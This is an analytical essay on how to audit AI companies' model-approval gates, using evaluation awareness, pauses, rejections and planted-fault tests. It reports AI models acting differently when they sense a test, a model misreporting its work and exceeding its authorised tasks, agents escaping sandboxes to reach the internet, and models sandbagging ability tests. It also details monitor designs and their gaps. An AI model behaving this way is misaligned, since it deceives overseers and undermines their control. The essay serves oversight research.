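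The table of topics shows a larger limitation of using the audit as an approval gate. The audit doesn't require anyone to explain why the model behaves as it does, because nobody in the industry can do so reliably. That is fair for an examination, but a team can pass with full marks and still have no idea what its successor will do. The audit also questions the people who built the model rather than the committee that approves it, so a company would need forecasts from the reviewers as well.

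### The compiler objection

Programmers routinely release machine code that they have never read and could not explain. A compiler generates these processor instructions from their source code, and they ship the program if it passes their tests. One could argue that reviewers don't need to understand a successor either, provided that their tests are reliable.

The objection is serious. Chan and colleagues use a similar comparison to explain how AI could improve oversight, since programming languages let people write more complex software that still behaves roughly as they intend. They add that compiler bugs are rare but can cause subtle problems. Requiring reviewers to understand everything would also rule out nearly all modern technology.

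Programmers can trust compilers because a language's definition specifies what the compiled program must do, and because millions of people have used the same compilers and reported their errors. A successor is new, and no document defines correct behaviour for every request someone might make.

Checks also differ in how much understanding they require. *Ascertaining Learning* (2026), a paper on university mathematics, distinguishes bounded checks from open-ended ones. Substituting a proposed solution back into an equation is a bounded check that anyone who knows arithmetic can do. Judging an unfamiliar proof is open-ended and takes nearly as much competence as writing one. The committee has to decide whether a successor is safe to connect to the company's systems, which is an open-ended question, unlike whether it can solve a set of coding problems.

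Better tools help only in part. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) points out that people must still operate a tool correctly, interpret its output and trust how it works. The paper extends this argument to computer-checked mathematical proofs, and says that if an AI writes a proof too long for people to read, they must trust the AI. That seems too strong, because a small, well-tested proof checker can reject an invalid proof whoever wrote it. People still have to judge whether the proven statement is the one they care about. The same problem arises when reviewers decide whether to approve a successor, because a test may precisely measure something that has little to do with the danger.

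Reviewers can approve a model without understanding its inner workings, but they then have to understand the tests, including what the tests leave out and who wrote them. They also need evidence that the tests catch known failures.

### Models that recognise a test

AI models can often recognise when they are being evaluated, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness, so they may behave differently when someone is checking. The compiler objection doesn't account for this, because a compiler translates a program the same way whether or not anyone checks the result.

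In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models a mixture of records from tests and from real use, and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 and a human comparison group scored 0.92. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which a group of experts published in February, concluded that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

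Recognising a test matters because models can behave differently when they do. OpenAI and Apollo Research found in 2025 that models took fewer covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, when they believed they were in a test than when they believed they were not. Anthropic reported that year that Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved more often in some cases when researchers suppressed internal signals connected with recognising a test. Apollo decided not to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because the model often remarked that it seemed to be in a test, and Apollo doubted that its good behaviour proved much without many further experiments.

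A small calculation shows how far this can distort a result. Say that a successor breaks a rule in 5% of tasks when it believes the task is real, and in 0.5% when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80% of the test tasks, the evidence file will report:

0.8 × 0.5% + 0.2 × 5% = 1.4%

In real use the rate would be 5%, more than three times as high. Even if the test code had no errors and the reviewers understood it perfectly, they would still underestimate the rate if they relied on the test result.

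Tests are still useful despite these findings. A model that fails a test shows that it can misbehave, and a test of ability, such as whether a model can write a working cyberattack, is easier to trust when the model succeeds than when it fails. The danger is in treating a clean result as proof of good behaviour. Developers can reduce that danger by building tests from records of real work, which give the model fewer clues that it is being tested, and by reporting how often the model appeared to recognise a test.

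The forecasting test can also show whether reviewers have considered that the successor may behave differently in tests than in use. Reviewers forecast how often it will break a rule in the remaining tests and how often it will do so in its first month of internal use. A reviewer who gives the same figure for both should be able to explain why she expects the same behavior in each.

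## Rejections that change nothing

Reviewers who correctly foresee a successor's faults protect nobody if they reject it and the company goes ahead anyway. A rejection is effective if it causes the company to change, delay, restrict or abandon the successor.

It is hard to establish what would have happened without a rejection. If reviewers refuse a release planned for 1 May and the company releases the model on 1 June, the rejection may have caused a month's delay. But if the company had no spare computers to run the model until June, the rejection caused no delay. An auditor can distinguish these cases only by checking the plan as it stood before the verdict, so the company should log the intended release date, access and safeguards when developers submit the model.

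### What to trace after a refusal

A refusal can lose its effect in at least five ways:

- **Resubmission.** Developers submit the same model again until the reviewers agree. A digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the model's files, shows whether anyone altered the model in between. New test results can be a good reason to reconsider an unchanged model, but a reworded summary is not.
- **Override.** A superior approves what the reviewers refused, as OpenAI's leadership could under the 2025 framework. The log needs the reviewers' recommendation, the superior's decision and the written reason.
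- **A new rule.** The company changes the requirement that the model failed. The auditor should compare the rules in force on the day of submission with those on the day of approval.
- **Internal use.** Employees keep using a model that the reviewers refused. Usage logs show this better than interviews do.
- **Another model.** The company drops the refused successor but trains a new one from the same base model (the network as it stands after the first and usually longest phase of training), or on the refused model's outputs. A family tree of models would reveal the connection.

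A company can also act before asking for approval. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without approval from the safety board it shared with OpenAI. Microsoft first denied this, then confirmed that it had run a small test without the board's prior review. Because the board had never refused the test, a log of its refusals would not have included it.

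### OpenAI's training pauses

After the Hugging Face breach in July 2026, OpenAI stopped research jobs in which its frontier models could run code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reports that the company then decided job by job which could resume. OpenAI had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. Its largest planned run was still on hold while it gathered evidence of alignment from smaller runs.

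Besides changing its timetable, OpenAI isolated research jobs more strictly and extended its monitoring. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers. Many jobs involving Astra had to wait until the company had moved them to more secure systems.

OpenAI attributes the slowdown to the breach and to early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. The breach was an accident that the existing approvals had failed to prevent. The response to the evidence about Astra is closer to approval working as intended, because OpenAI had set the threshold beforehand and acted before it released the model. The Free Press Journal reports that the company maintained its new measures were not solely a response to the breach. Minutes from before the breach would help to test that claim, because they could show whether anyone already wanted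 to hold the largest run. The auditor would also need that run's original start date, since a hold delays nothing while the computers are still being installed.

In September, OpenAI paused training of its top models for 11 days after a model in training got limited access to the live internet on the 20th. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* quotes the company as saying it would resume only after confirming that it had closed the gap and testing the system further by attacking it.

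OpenAI also said that it would not resume training the model involved, even though the training already penalised this behaviour correctly. Giving up a model is a substantial consequence, but how substantial depends on how much training OpenAI discarded and whether a near-copy replaced the model. The gate contributed little to this result, because people had approved the run on an assumption that proved false. The safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded.

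Even the order to stop was slow to take effect. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff were unsure whether it was supposed to. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a human reviewer had acknowledged the alert. Under the rules OpenAI described in August, staff were expected to pause an activity if they could not rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes of a top-priority alert. OpenAI has since built a "Control Room" that can halt further output from a research job within 35 seconds of being told to, according to IT之家. This makes the stop itself faster, but people may still hesitate to order it.

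The pause apparently hurt OpenAI's competitive position. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI cited this harm when it called for common standards, under which a cautious company would not lose ground to its rivals. This is some evidence that OpenAI would not have paused on its own, and it gives reviewers a reason to expect more resistance next time.

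In a lawsuit reported in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California's attorney general describes the breach as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", and accuses OpenAI of putting growth and speed ahead of safety. If these allegations are right, the pauses were exceptions in a company that usually went ahead. An auditor could check this by looking at what OpenAI did after the incidents that were not reported in the news.

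### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the company had found more deceptive behaviour in Astra than in its predecessor. In some tests the model did not accurately report what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and on how it told users about its work.

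This is the best public example of a company rejecting its own successor model. OpenAI named the model and the standard it failed, and made the decision before release. But it did so eight days after the September incident, in a month when its chief executive had publicly supported slower development. The same test results might have led to approval at a less sensitive time. The public explanation also leaves unclear who made the decision. If the Safety Advisory Group recommended refusal and leadership accepted, the approval process worked as designed. If leadership decided alone, the case shows that OpenAI will hold back a model but gives little evidence of whether it listens to its reviewers.

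Reports differ on how final the decision is. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had scrapped the release. In November, OpenAI listed the model among those it holds back when it needs "more time to meet our safety standards", which sounds like a delay. The rejection would be effective in either case, as long as any later release comes with a real repair.

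OpenAI could train another successor from GPT-6.1 Astra's base model. That would be a sensible fix if the deception came from later training, but if it came from the base model, the new successor could have the same fault. Reviewers of any model trained from that base should therefore see the results that led to Astra's rejection and the new model's results on the same tests.

Jain also said that OpenAI applies a particularly high standard to models it releases to users, so employees might be allowed to use a model that customers can't. That may be reasonable if the safeguards are stronger inside the company, but rejecting the model for public release would still leave the risks of internal deployment in place.

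### Anthropic's pauses

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026 that Claude models had reached the internet and outside systems during three security evaluations. CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents* reports that the company paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models for several weeks and briefly halted its internal ones. Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security work and built a classifier that blocks attempts to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person.

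The company also suspended high-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks, for several weeks, according to the Russian news report *Anthropic остановила кибериспытания Claude после несанкционированных действий моделей* (2026). Most of this training had resumed by the end of August, but some environments were still waiting for a manual check or a classifier update.

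The incidents prompted these pauses, which restricted some training environments. A successor can keep learning in other environments and still arrive on schedule, so the auditor has to check whether the pauses delayed any particular model or reduced what it learned. Pausing evaluations can even weaken the approval process, because reviewers get less evidence if the release date stays the same.

Anthropic later decided to postpone training its next generation of AI from November 2026 to January 2027. Exame's *Dona do Claude adia treinamento da próxima geração de IA* (2026) reports that Amodei called the delay preventive, said he might extend it, and let smaller-scale research continue. The delay should not be counted as a rejection, because nobody had refused a finished model.

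Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* reports that Anthropic paused the first phase of training for a new base model for more than a month to strengthen protection against theft. This may be the same delay or an earlier one, and an auditor should find out which before adding the two together. In the filing, Anthropic warned investors that such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors.

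In an older case, an internal objection worked without any incident. In February 2025, members of Anthropic's safety team warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was about to launch, might help people make biological weapons. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), relaying Bloomberg, reports that he ordered more tests despite pressure from competitors and a funding round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. After almost a week, the team concluded that the model was less capable than feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late. The objection turned out to be mistaken and the model stayed as it was, but the team had time to find that out, which is a good result that a count of altered models would miss.

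### A refusal from outside: Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. Three days later the US government barred foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

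The refusal had an effect. Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days, and Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also raises more false alarms during ordinary programming. An auditor can usually only guess what a company would have done without a refusal, but in this case Anthropic had stated its preference. The company complied, but its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that a narrow weakness did not justify recalling the model.

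It is harder to say whether the refusal was well founded. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the one demonstration of an attack. It argued that applying the same standard across the industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic was defending its own product, but others can repeat these tests. The government gave no details of its concern in the original letter. Fortune (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick later said officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, which is a much broader aim than fixing one weakness.

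Politics may also have played a part. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval* points to Anthropic's tense relationship with the Pentagon and cites a report that officials had raised no objection when Anthropic told them of the planned release. OpenAI met similar resistance that month, when it limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request and officials approved access customer by customer. Its chief executive said this was not the arrangement the company preferred for the long term.

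Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, which its author says does not represent OpenAI's view, argues that nobody knew what a company had to do to get permission. It predicts that without a standard, the government will answer "no" every time. Such refusals would be as uninformative as empty approvals. The prediction was too strong, since the government relented and Fable 5 returned even though, by Anthropic's account, governments still had no agreed standard for when to act. But the essay is right that a company can't reliably repair a model if it doesn't know what was wrong. Reviewers inside a company should also give written reasons, so that developers know what to fix.

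### When the company changes the rule

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, dropped the company's pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic argued that stopping alone would do little for safety if less careful rivals carried on. Critics reply that the pledge was meant to hold under competition, since a company without competitors could easily stop. Both arguments have merit. If reviewers now find the safeguards inadequate, the company is no longer committed to pausing, though it can still choose to wait, as it did with the training of its next generation of models.

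OpenAI gives other reasons for revising its Preparedness Framework. In April 2025, it said it wanted clearer criteria and would focus on risks that are, among other things, measurable and severe. It moved persuasion out of the framework and into its usage rules, which include limits on political campaigning. After that, a model with a worrying ability to persuade would no longer fail this review. The company began the 2026 rewrite because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds in a document that dates largely from 2023, and it promised stronger safeguards earlier in development. Updating old rules makes sense, but a company has the most to gain from softening a threshold when a model is about to cross it.

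A dispute from May 2025 shows what an auditor can find out. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth level of safeguards, ASL-4, by the time its models reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* accused the company of breaking this promise when it released Claude Opus 4 under the third level. Anthropic answered that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. It later added that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4, but Obsolete noted that the policy still lacked the detailed warning-sign tests originally promised. The revision came seven months before the release, which is evidence against a last-minute change to let that model through. The complaint about openness is fairer, because Anthropic's main version history did not mention the dropped promise, and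 readers had to find it in a marked-up document linked from the same page.

Timing and disclosure are useful clues, but the stated reason for a change matters most. Suppose a company rejects any successor that exceeds its permissions in more than 2% of test tasks. A successor scores 2.6%, and the company raises the limit to 3%. If it says that a third of the recorded violations were grading errors, it should correct the score to about 1.7% and keep the 2% limit. If it says that 3% is safe enough, it should be able to point to evidence it lacked when it chose 2%.

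The auditor can also apply the old and new rules to past successors. A genuine correction should sometimes make the rule stricter, or at least change verdicts on models that nobody is waiting to release. If only the pending model's verdict changes, the company has probably moved the threshold to fit that model. The company can guard against this by judging every submitted model by the rule in force on the day of submission and logging any exception as an override.

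### Two measures of effect

The first measure is the share of rejections followed by a material change, meaning a change to the model, its safeguards or its access that addresses the reviewers' reason, or the end of the project. The second is the median delay caused, the middle value when the delays are in order of length. This invented record of six rejections shows how to calculate them:

| Rejection | What the company did next | Material change | Delay caused |
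|---|---|---|---|
| A | Retrained the model to remove the fault, then got approval | Yes | 40 days |
| B | Resubmitted the same model with a new summary | No | 7 days |
| C | Released the model on time after an executive overruled the reviewers | No | 0 days |
| D | Removed the model's internet access, then released it | Yes | 12 days |
| E | Let staff keep using the model; a hardware shortage postponed wider use by 30 days | No | 0 days |
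| F | Abandoned the model | Yes | No end date |

Three of the six rejections led to a material change, so the share is 50%. For the median, an abandoned model counts as the longest delay. The order is then 0, 0, 7, 12, 40 and F, and the median lies halfway between the third and fourth values:

(7 + 12) / 2 = 9.5 days

A mean would not work because case F has no number of days. The median also depends on deciding what caused each delay. If the company credited the 30 days in case E to its reviewers, the median would rise to 21 days, even though the hardware shortage would have delayed the model anyway.

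Suppose the auditor then discovers that the developers in case F trained a new model from the same base, left the fault in place and released it 21 days after the original date. F no longer counts as a material change, so the share falls to 33%, but the median stays at 9.5 days. A company that reported only the median could therefore hide that a refused model had returned under another name.

Six cases are too few for a precise estimate. Even if the cases are independent, three successes in six give a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 88% for the long-run share. The auditor should read each case as well as the total, starting with the rejections that would have cost the company most. Executives can easily accept the rejection of a minor model they already wanted to drop, and a few of those would raise the share without showing that anyone could stop a flagship model.

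## Testing the gate with known failures

An auditor can't be sure what the signs in a decision log mean, because nobody knows how many of the submitted successors were flawed. A company can remove that uncertainty by giving its reviewers a successor it already knows they should refuse. If they approve it, careful developers and a low rate of flawed successors can't explain the approval.

Ghanem reports on a 2025 contest held by DARPA, a research agency of the US defence department, in which automated systems found 54 of 63 planted software vulnerabilities, a catch rate of 86%. The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had known about. That may be more impressive, but nobody can calculate a catch rate for real flaws, because their total number is unknown.

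A company can test its approval gate by planting a fault in an evidence file, training a flawed model, or bringing back an old file whose model later failed.

### A fault in the evidence file

The cheapest test is to see whether reviewers notice something wrong in what they read. A tester who belongs neither to the development team nor to the committee prepares it as follows:

1. She chooses a fault that would require a refusal or a new safeguard under the company's written criteria.
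2. She puts it into a copy of the evidence file. For example, she leaves an incident out of the summary but keeps its entry in the log, or changes a test score so that it no longer matches the raw results.
3. She writes down the fault and what counts as catching it, and gives the note to someone who has no vote.
4. The reviewers read the copy and submit private verdicts with reasons.
5. She reveals the fault before any verdict takes effect, and the reviewers start again with the true file.

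Reviewers count as catching the fault only if they name it, not if they refuse approval for an unrelated reason. The fault also has to leave a trace that a careful reader could find. If the tester deletes every mention of an incident, she is testing whether anyone asks for the original logs, which is useful but should have its own score.

Leaving an incident out of the review file is a realistic way to test the gate. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI on 27 June, about two weeks before the breach, and that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs. Reviewers whose file left out such an alert would have trusted the sandbox too much.

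Medical publishing gives a rough idea of how well experts find planted errors. Sara Schroter and colleagues (2008) inserted nine major errors into a paper and sent it to 607 reviewers for the medical journal BMJ. The reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine (29%), and training improved their results on later papers only slightly. A committee that spends days on one file may do better than a single reviewer, but a company should test this rather than assume it.

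The test might take the tester a few days, plus the reviewers' time. It covers only the file, so a committee could spot every altered number and still approve a dangerous successor because the company's tests measured the wrong thing.

### Keeping the fault out of a real decision

The company might act on the altered file, so at least three people should know about the fault: the tester, a deputy who can reveal it if the tester is ill, and someone outside the committee with the authority to stop the successor. The reviewers should know that the company runs such tests, but not when. An outside organisation could also keep the answers, so that the company does not judge its own results. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, describes agreements that OpenAI signed with four independent assessors on 16 November 2026.

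Inventing an incident is safer than hiding a real one. If the tester adds a fictitious incident to the log and leaves it out of the summary, the file makes the successor look worse than it is. If the test goes wrong, the company might reject a sound model, which it can correct the next day. Hiding a real incident could lead the company to release a dangerous model. Afterwards, the tester must remove the fictitious incident from every record, or it may appear as fact in a later risk assessment.

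The company should also have a technical lock in case people forget about the test. The system that gives a successor new access can require an approval that carries the digital fingerprint of the true evidence file. Approving the altered copy then grants no access, even if everyone who knew about the test is away.

### A model trained to be flawed

A company has to submit a flawed model to learn whether the whole process would find the flaw. One team trains a copy of an existing model to have a hidden flaw, such as pursuing a goal it conceals from its developers, and confirms that the flaw appears in the model's behaviour. It also trains a similar copy without the flaw. The company's usual testers examine both models without knowing which is which and write an evidence file for each. The reviewers then vote. The company keeps both models in a sealed sandbox throughout and deletes them afterwards,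 whatever the verdict.

This takes much more work than altering a file, mainly because the testers need as long as they would for a real successor. The training itself can be fairly small. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) gave models hidden behaviours by training them further on 6,000 example conversations or 40,000 documents. However, an artificial flaw may be easier or harder to find than one that arises by accident.

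In the best-known exercise of this kind, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to seek high scores from the automatic grader used in its training, even when this did not serve the user. Four teams of human auditors who did not know the objective had three days to find it. The three teams that succeeded could examine the model's internals and its training data. The team that failed could only send the model messages and read its replies. Four teams are too few to estimate a catch rate, but the result suggests that reviewers who rely only on conversations with a successor are at a serious disadvantage.

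Later studies often replaced the human teams with AI investigators, which makes hundreds of attempts practical. In 2025, Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic reported that an AI investigator found the same model's hidden objective in 13% of single attempts, and 42% of the time when it combined the findings of many parallel investigations.

Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that it would not readily confess, and had an AI investigator examine every model 16 times with each set of tools. With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which used another model to write many varied texts for the examined model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. The scoring was lenient, because the investigator could make ten guesses and needed only one to be right.

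The results also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the flaw into the models. With the best tool, the investigator succeeded in 86.6% of runs on one group of models trained on documents. Most of the tool's advantage disappeared on models trained on example conversations and given the stronger training against confessing. A company could therefore report a high or a low catch rate for the same process by choosing how to train its test models.

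When the investigator could also read summaries of 50 earlier test conversations, its overall success rate fell to 30.9%. It found excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but found another behaviour in only 37, down from 60. Reports should therefore give catch rates for each type of flaw.

Every model in that study had a flaw, and the investigator knew it, so the study could not measure false alarms. A 2025 exercise led by Jordan Taylor at the UK's AI Security Institute also included sound models. One team trained five models, some of which deliberately did badly on ability tests, and another team tried to identify them but could not do so reliably. A small amount of further training brought out the hidden abilities, but it sometimes improved the sound models too.

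None of these exercises involved a release committee, but they suggest how often good investigators find a hidden flaw. A committee that relies on those investigators' reports is unlikely to find one more often.

### Resubmitting an old file

A company can also test its reviewers with one of its own past mistakes. It picks a model that showed a serious flaw after approval and restores the evidence file exactly as the reviewers had it on the day of the decision. It removes names, dates and other clues, then mixes the file with those of models that have long performed well. Reviewers who took no part in the original decisions then judge each file as if it were new.

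Only the person who prepares the files needs to know which is which. No live decision depends on the result, so the risk is close to zero. The test mostly takes up the reviewers' time.

The psychologists Douglas Peters and Stephen Ceci (1982) ran a similar test on scientific journals. They took 12 published articles, changed the authors' names and institutions, and sent each to the journal that had printed it. Three were recognised as resubmissions. Reviewers rejected eight of the other nine, most for serious flaws in method. The experiment could not show whether the original acceptances or the later rejections were right, but a company that resubmits the file of a model that later failed knows that rejection is the right verdict.

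Recognition is a bigger problem for AI companies because few models have failed badly and most reviewers will have heard about each case. The old file may also lack the information needed to justify a refusal. With OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update, for example, a reader could have done little more than ask about the expert testers' unease. The company should decide beforehand what a good reviewer could have concluded from the file. If the file supported no conclusion, the tests were at fault, and the company can't use the case to score reviewers.

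### How many cases are needed

The calculation behind the rule of three also works for planted faults. If reviewers catch all n of them and the cases are independent, the lower 95% bound on their catch rate c is:

c = 0.05^(1/n)

For five out of five, c is 0.55, so the result supports a catch rate above 50%. For 14 out of 14 it is 0.81, which supports a rate above 80%. A single miss makes the requirement considerably stricter:

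| Catch rate to support | Faults needed with no misses | Faults needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| Above 50% | 5 | 8 |
| Above 80% | 14 | 22 |
| Above 90% | 29 | 46 |

Showing that a gate is bad takes fewer planted faults than showing that it is good. If reviewers miss all five planted faults, the upper 95% confidence bound on their catch rate is 45%. But one miss in 14 does not prove that a gate is poor, since reviewers who catch 90% of faults on average would catch all 14 only 23% of the time.

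The test must also include files without flaws, because a committee that refused everything would catch all 14 flawed ones. If a committee refuses 12 of 14 flawed files and 2 of 14 sound ones, it approves 14% of the flawed files and 86% of the sound ones, a ratio of one to six. If 10% of successors are flawed, about 1.8% of those the committee approves will be flawed.

If the company plants a fault in every fourth submission, a committee that makes 12 decisions a year will need almost five years to reach 14 cases. Old files and practice files can supply more cases. Private verdicts also help, because three faults shown to five reviewers give 15 individual results. These results aren't independent, but they can reveal a reviewer who never notices a fault.

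### Rare faults are easier to miss

People are more likely to miss things that are rare. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures, much as an airport screener looks for weapons in luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) found the same effect among experts at work. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms showing cancer and 50 without it into the normal workload of a breast-screening service. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When radiologists later saw the same 100 cases in a session where half showed cancer, they missed only 12%.

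A company that tests its reviewers with a batch of files, half of them flawed, will probably overestimate how well they do in ordinary work. The overestimate should be largest at a gate where real flaws are rare.

Airports use planted cases partly to counter this. Software projects images of weapons or bombs into X-ray pictures of real bags, and tells the screener straight after the decision that the threat was artificial. This makes threats less rare and lets airports measure each screener's catch rate. In laboratory experiments, Wolfe and colleagues found in 2007 that short periods of practice with frequent targets and full feedback helped people stay alert afterwards, when targets were rare again. The size of the effect may be quite different for a committee, because reading an evidence file takes days rather than the seconds needed to search a picture.

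### Reviewers who learn to recognise a test

Reviewers may learn what planted faults look like. A tester might always alter the same appendix, or write made-up incidents in a slightly different style. If reviewers recognise half of the tests and catch 95% of the faults in those, but only 40% of the faults in the rest, their measured catch rate will be about 68%, while their catch rate in real work would be 40%.

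The company can check whether reviewers recognize the tests by asking them, after each decision and before revealing the answer, how likely they think it is that the file was a test. If they rate the altered files as more likely to be tests than the genuine ones but can't point to a fault, something else has given the tests away. Tests are harder to recognize when the company uses different testers, introduces new kinds of fault, and leaves long, irregular gaps between tests.

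Some suspicion is useful. If reviewers read every file closely because any of them might be a test, they also review the real successors more carefully. Planted errors do harm when a reviewer finds one and stops looking. A tester can detect this by occasionally planting two errors in the same file.

### OpenAI's replay of the Hugging Face incident

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI published the result of testing its expanded monitoring system on a real failure. It had replayed the recorded activity of the agents that breached Hugging Face. Business Today reports that, in the replay, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before the breach.

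Because the outcome was known, this reconstruction is stronger evidence than a general assurance that monitoring has improved. But OpenAI had expanded the system in response to the same incident, so its engineers knew what it would have to detect. Diario TI, a Spanish-language technology news site, notes that the company did the reconstruction itself and that nobody has published an independent validation. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) also lists simulated attacks and red-teaming among the ways the company evaluates the monitors. Those tests are a better guide to unfamiliar failures, provided that different people design the attacks and tune the monitors.

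A replay also can't show what people would have done. OpenAI believes that the warning "would have given our responders time to interrupt", according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. Thirty hours is long enough, but the company had already failed to act on warnings in the weeks before the breach. In September a person began looking at an alert within three minutes, yet staff took hours to stop the training run.

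Chan and colleagues propose a broader version of this test. A company would instruct a model to sabotage research in a sealed copy of the company's systems. It would then report the percentage of attempts that its oversight detected. They warn that a model acting on instructions may behave differently from one that misbehaves unprompted, and that companies with good results may be the only ones to publish them.

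All of this tests monitors and, at best, the staff who respond to alerts. It doesn't show whether the people at an approval gate would have refused to let the agents run. According to Diario TI, OpenAI's monitors for misaligned behaviour were not active in the evaluations where the incident began. A planted-fault test for approvers could use a request to run such an evaluation, with a statement deep in an appendix that nobody will be monitoring it.

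### Failures found after approval

A company can test its review process against real failures as they come to light, without having to invent any. Chan and colleagues call one such measure "oversight effectiveness retrospectives". The company would take a random sample of research outputs produced by AI, such as code changes or analyses of experiments, and record what kind of human review each one had and how much AI assisted with that review. It would also record any defects, their severity, and whether they were found during review, afterwards, or only once the output was in use. From these records, it would calculate the share of outputs with defects and how long the defects took to find.

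The same record works for whole successors. Suppose a company approves 12 in a year and learns of a serious flaw in one within 30 days, in two more within 90 days and in another within 180. The known share of flawed approvals rises from 8% to 25%, then 33%. Newer successors will look safer than older ones because they have had less time to fail, so an auditor should compare them at the same age and after a similar amount of use.

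The measure also depends on how hard the company looks for problems. Random checks partly address this. Diario TI reports that in OpenAI's monitoring, a lightweight first filter selects activity for closer examination, and the system also passes on a random 5% of what the filter did not flag. A company could likewise choose some approved successors at random and re-examine them thoroughly, without waiting for complaints. OpenAI has also described using reasoning models to search real conversations for signs that a model failed its users, even when the users had not noticed.

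Chan and colleagues rate the feasibility of their retrospectives as low to moderate. People can disagree about what counts as a defect, and existing checks may be better at finding human errors than AI errors. Retrospectives are also slow, and they come too late when a flaw causes serious harm. They can still improve the faster tests. When OpenAI's long-horizon model failed in unexpected ways during internal use, the company built new evaluations from those failures before restoring limited access. A tester could also use the same failures as planted faults.

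### Whether planted faults are easier than real ones

A tester who needs a clear right answer tends to choose faults that are easy to describe, and those may also be easy to find. Undercover checks at US airports suggest that performance can fall sharply in a more realistic test. ABC News reported in 2015 that government testers had got mock weapons or explosives past security in 67 of 70 attempts, even though screeners had practised on projected images for years.

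Ghanem proposes measuring the difference in software checking by dividing the checker's miss rate on the builder's own flaws by its miss rate on flaws that someone else planted. A ratio of 1 means the builder's flaws are no harder for that checker to find than the planted ones, and a higher ratio means the builder and checker tend to miss the same flaws.

Suppose reviewers miss 3 of 14 planted faults, or 21%. Over the same period, they refuse four successors with real flaws and approve six whose flaws emerge later, a miss rate of 60%. They therefore miss real flaws about 2.8 times as often as planted ones. The true ratio is probably higher, because some missed flaws will not have emerged yet. The gap would likely arise because the reviewers rely on the developers' own tests and miss the flaws those tests miss.

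With so few cases, the ratio is only a rough guide. If planted faults are easier to catch than real ones, a catch rate of 90% may be far too optimistic. A low rate is still informative, because reviewers who miss most of the easy faults will almost certainly miss the hard ones.

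## Setting thresholds for failure

A company could record all five signs, plant faults every few months and publish the results without ever having to act on them. Chan and colleagues propose metrics for the automation and oversight of AI research, but Bodkin and colleagues point out that such metrics don't specify which value would indicate too much risk. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some figures of this kind, including how much of their research AI does and how often people have to intervene. According to Bodkin and colleagues, neither company has proposed a value at which its figures would trigger limits.

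### What the newest proposals specify

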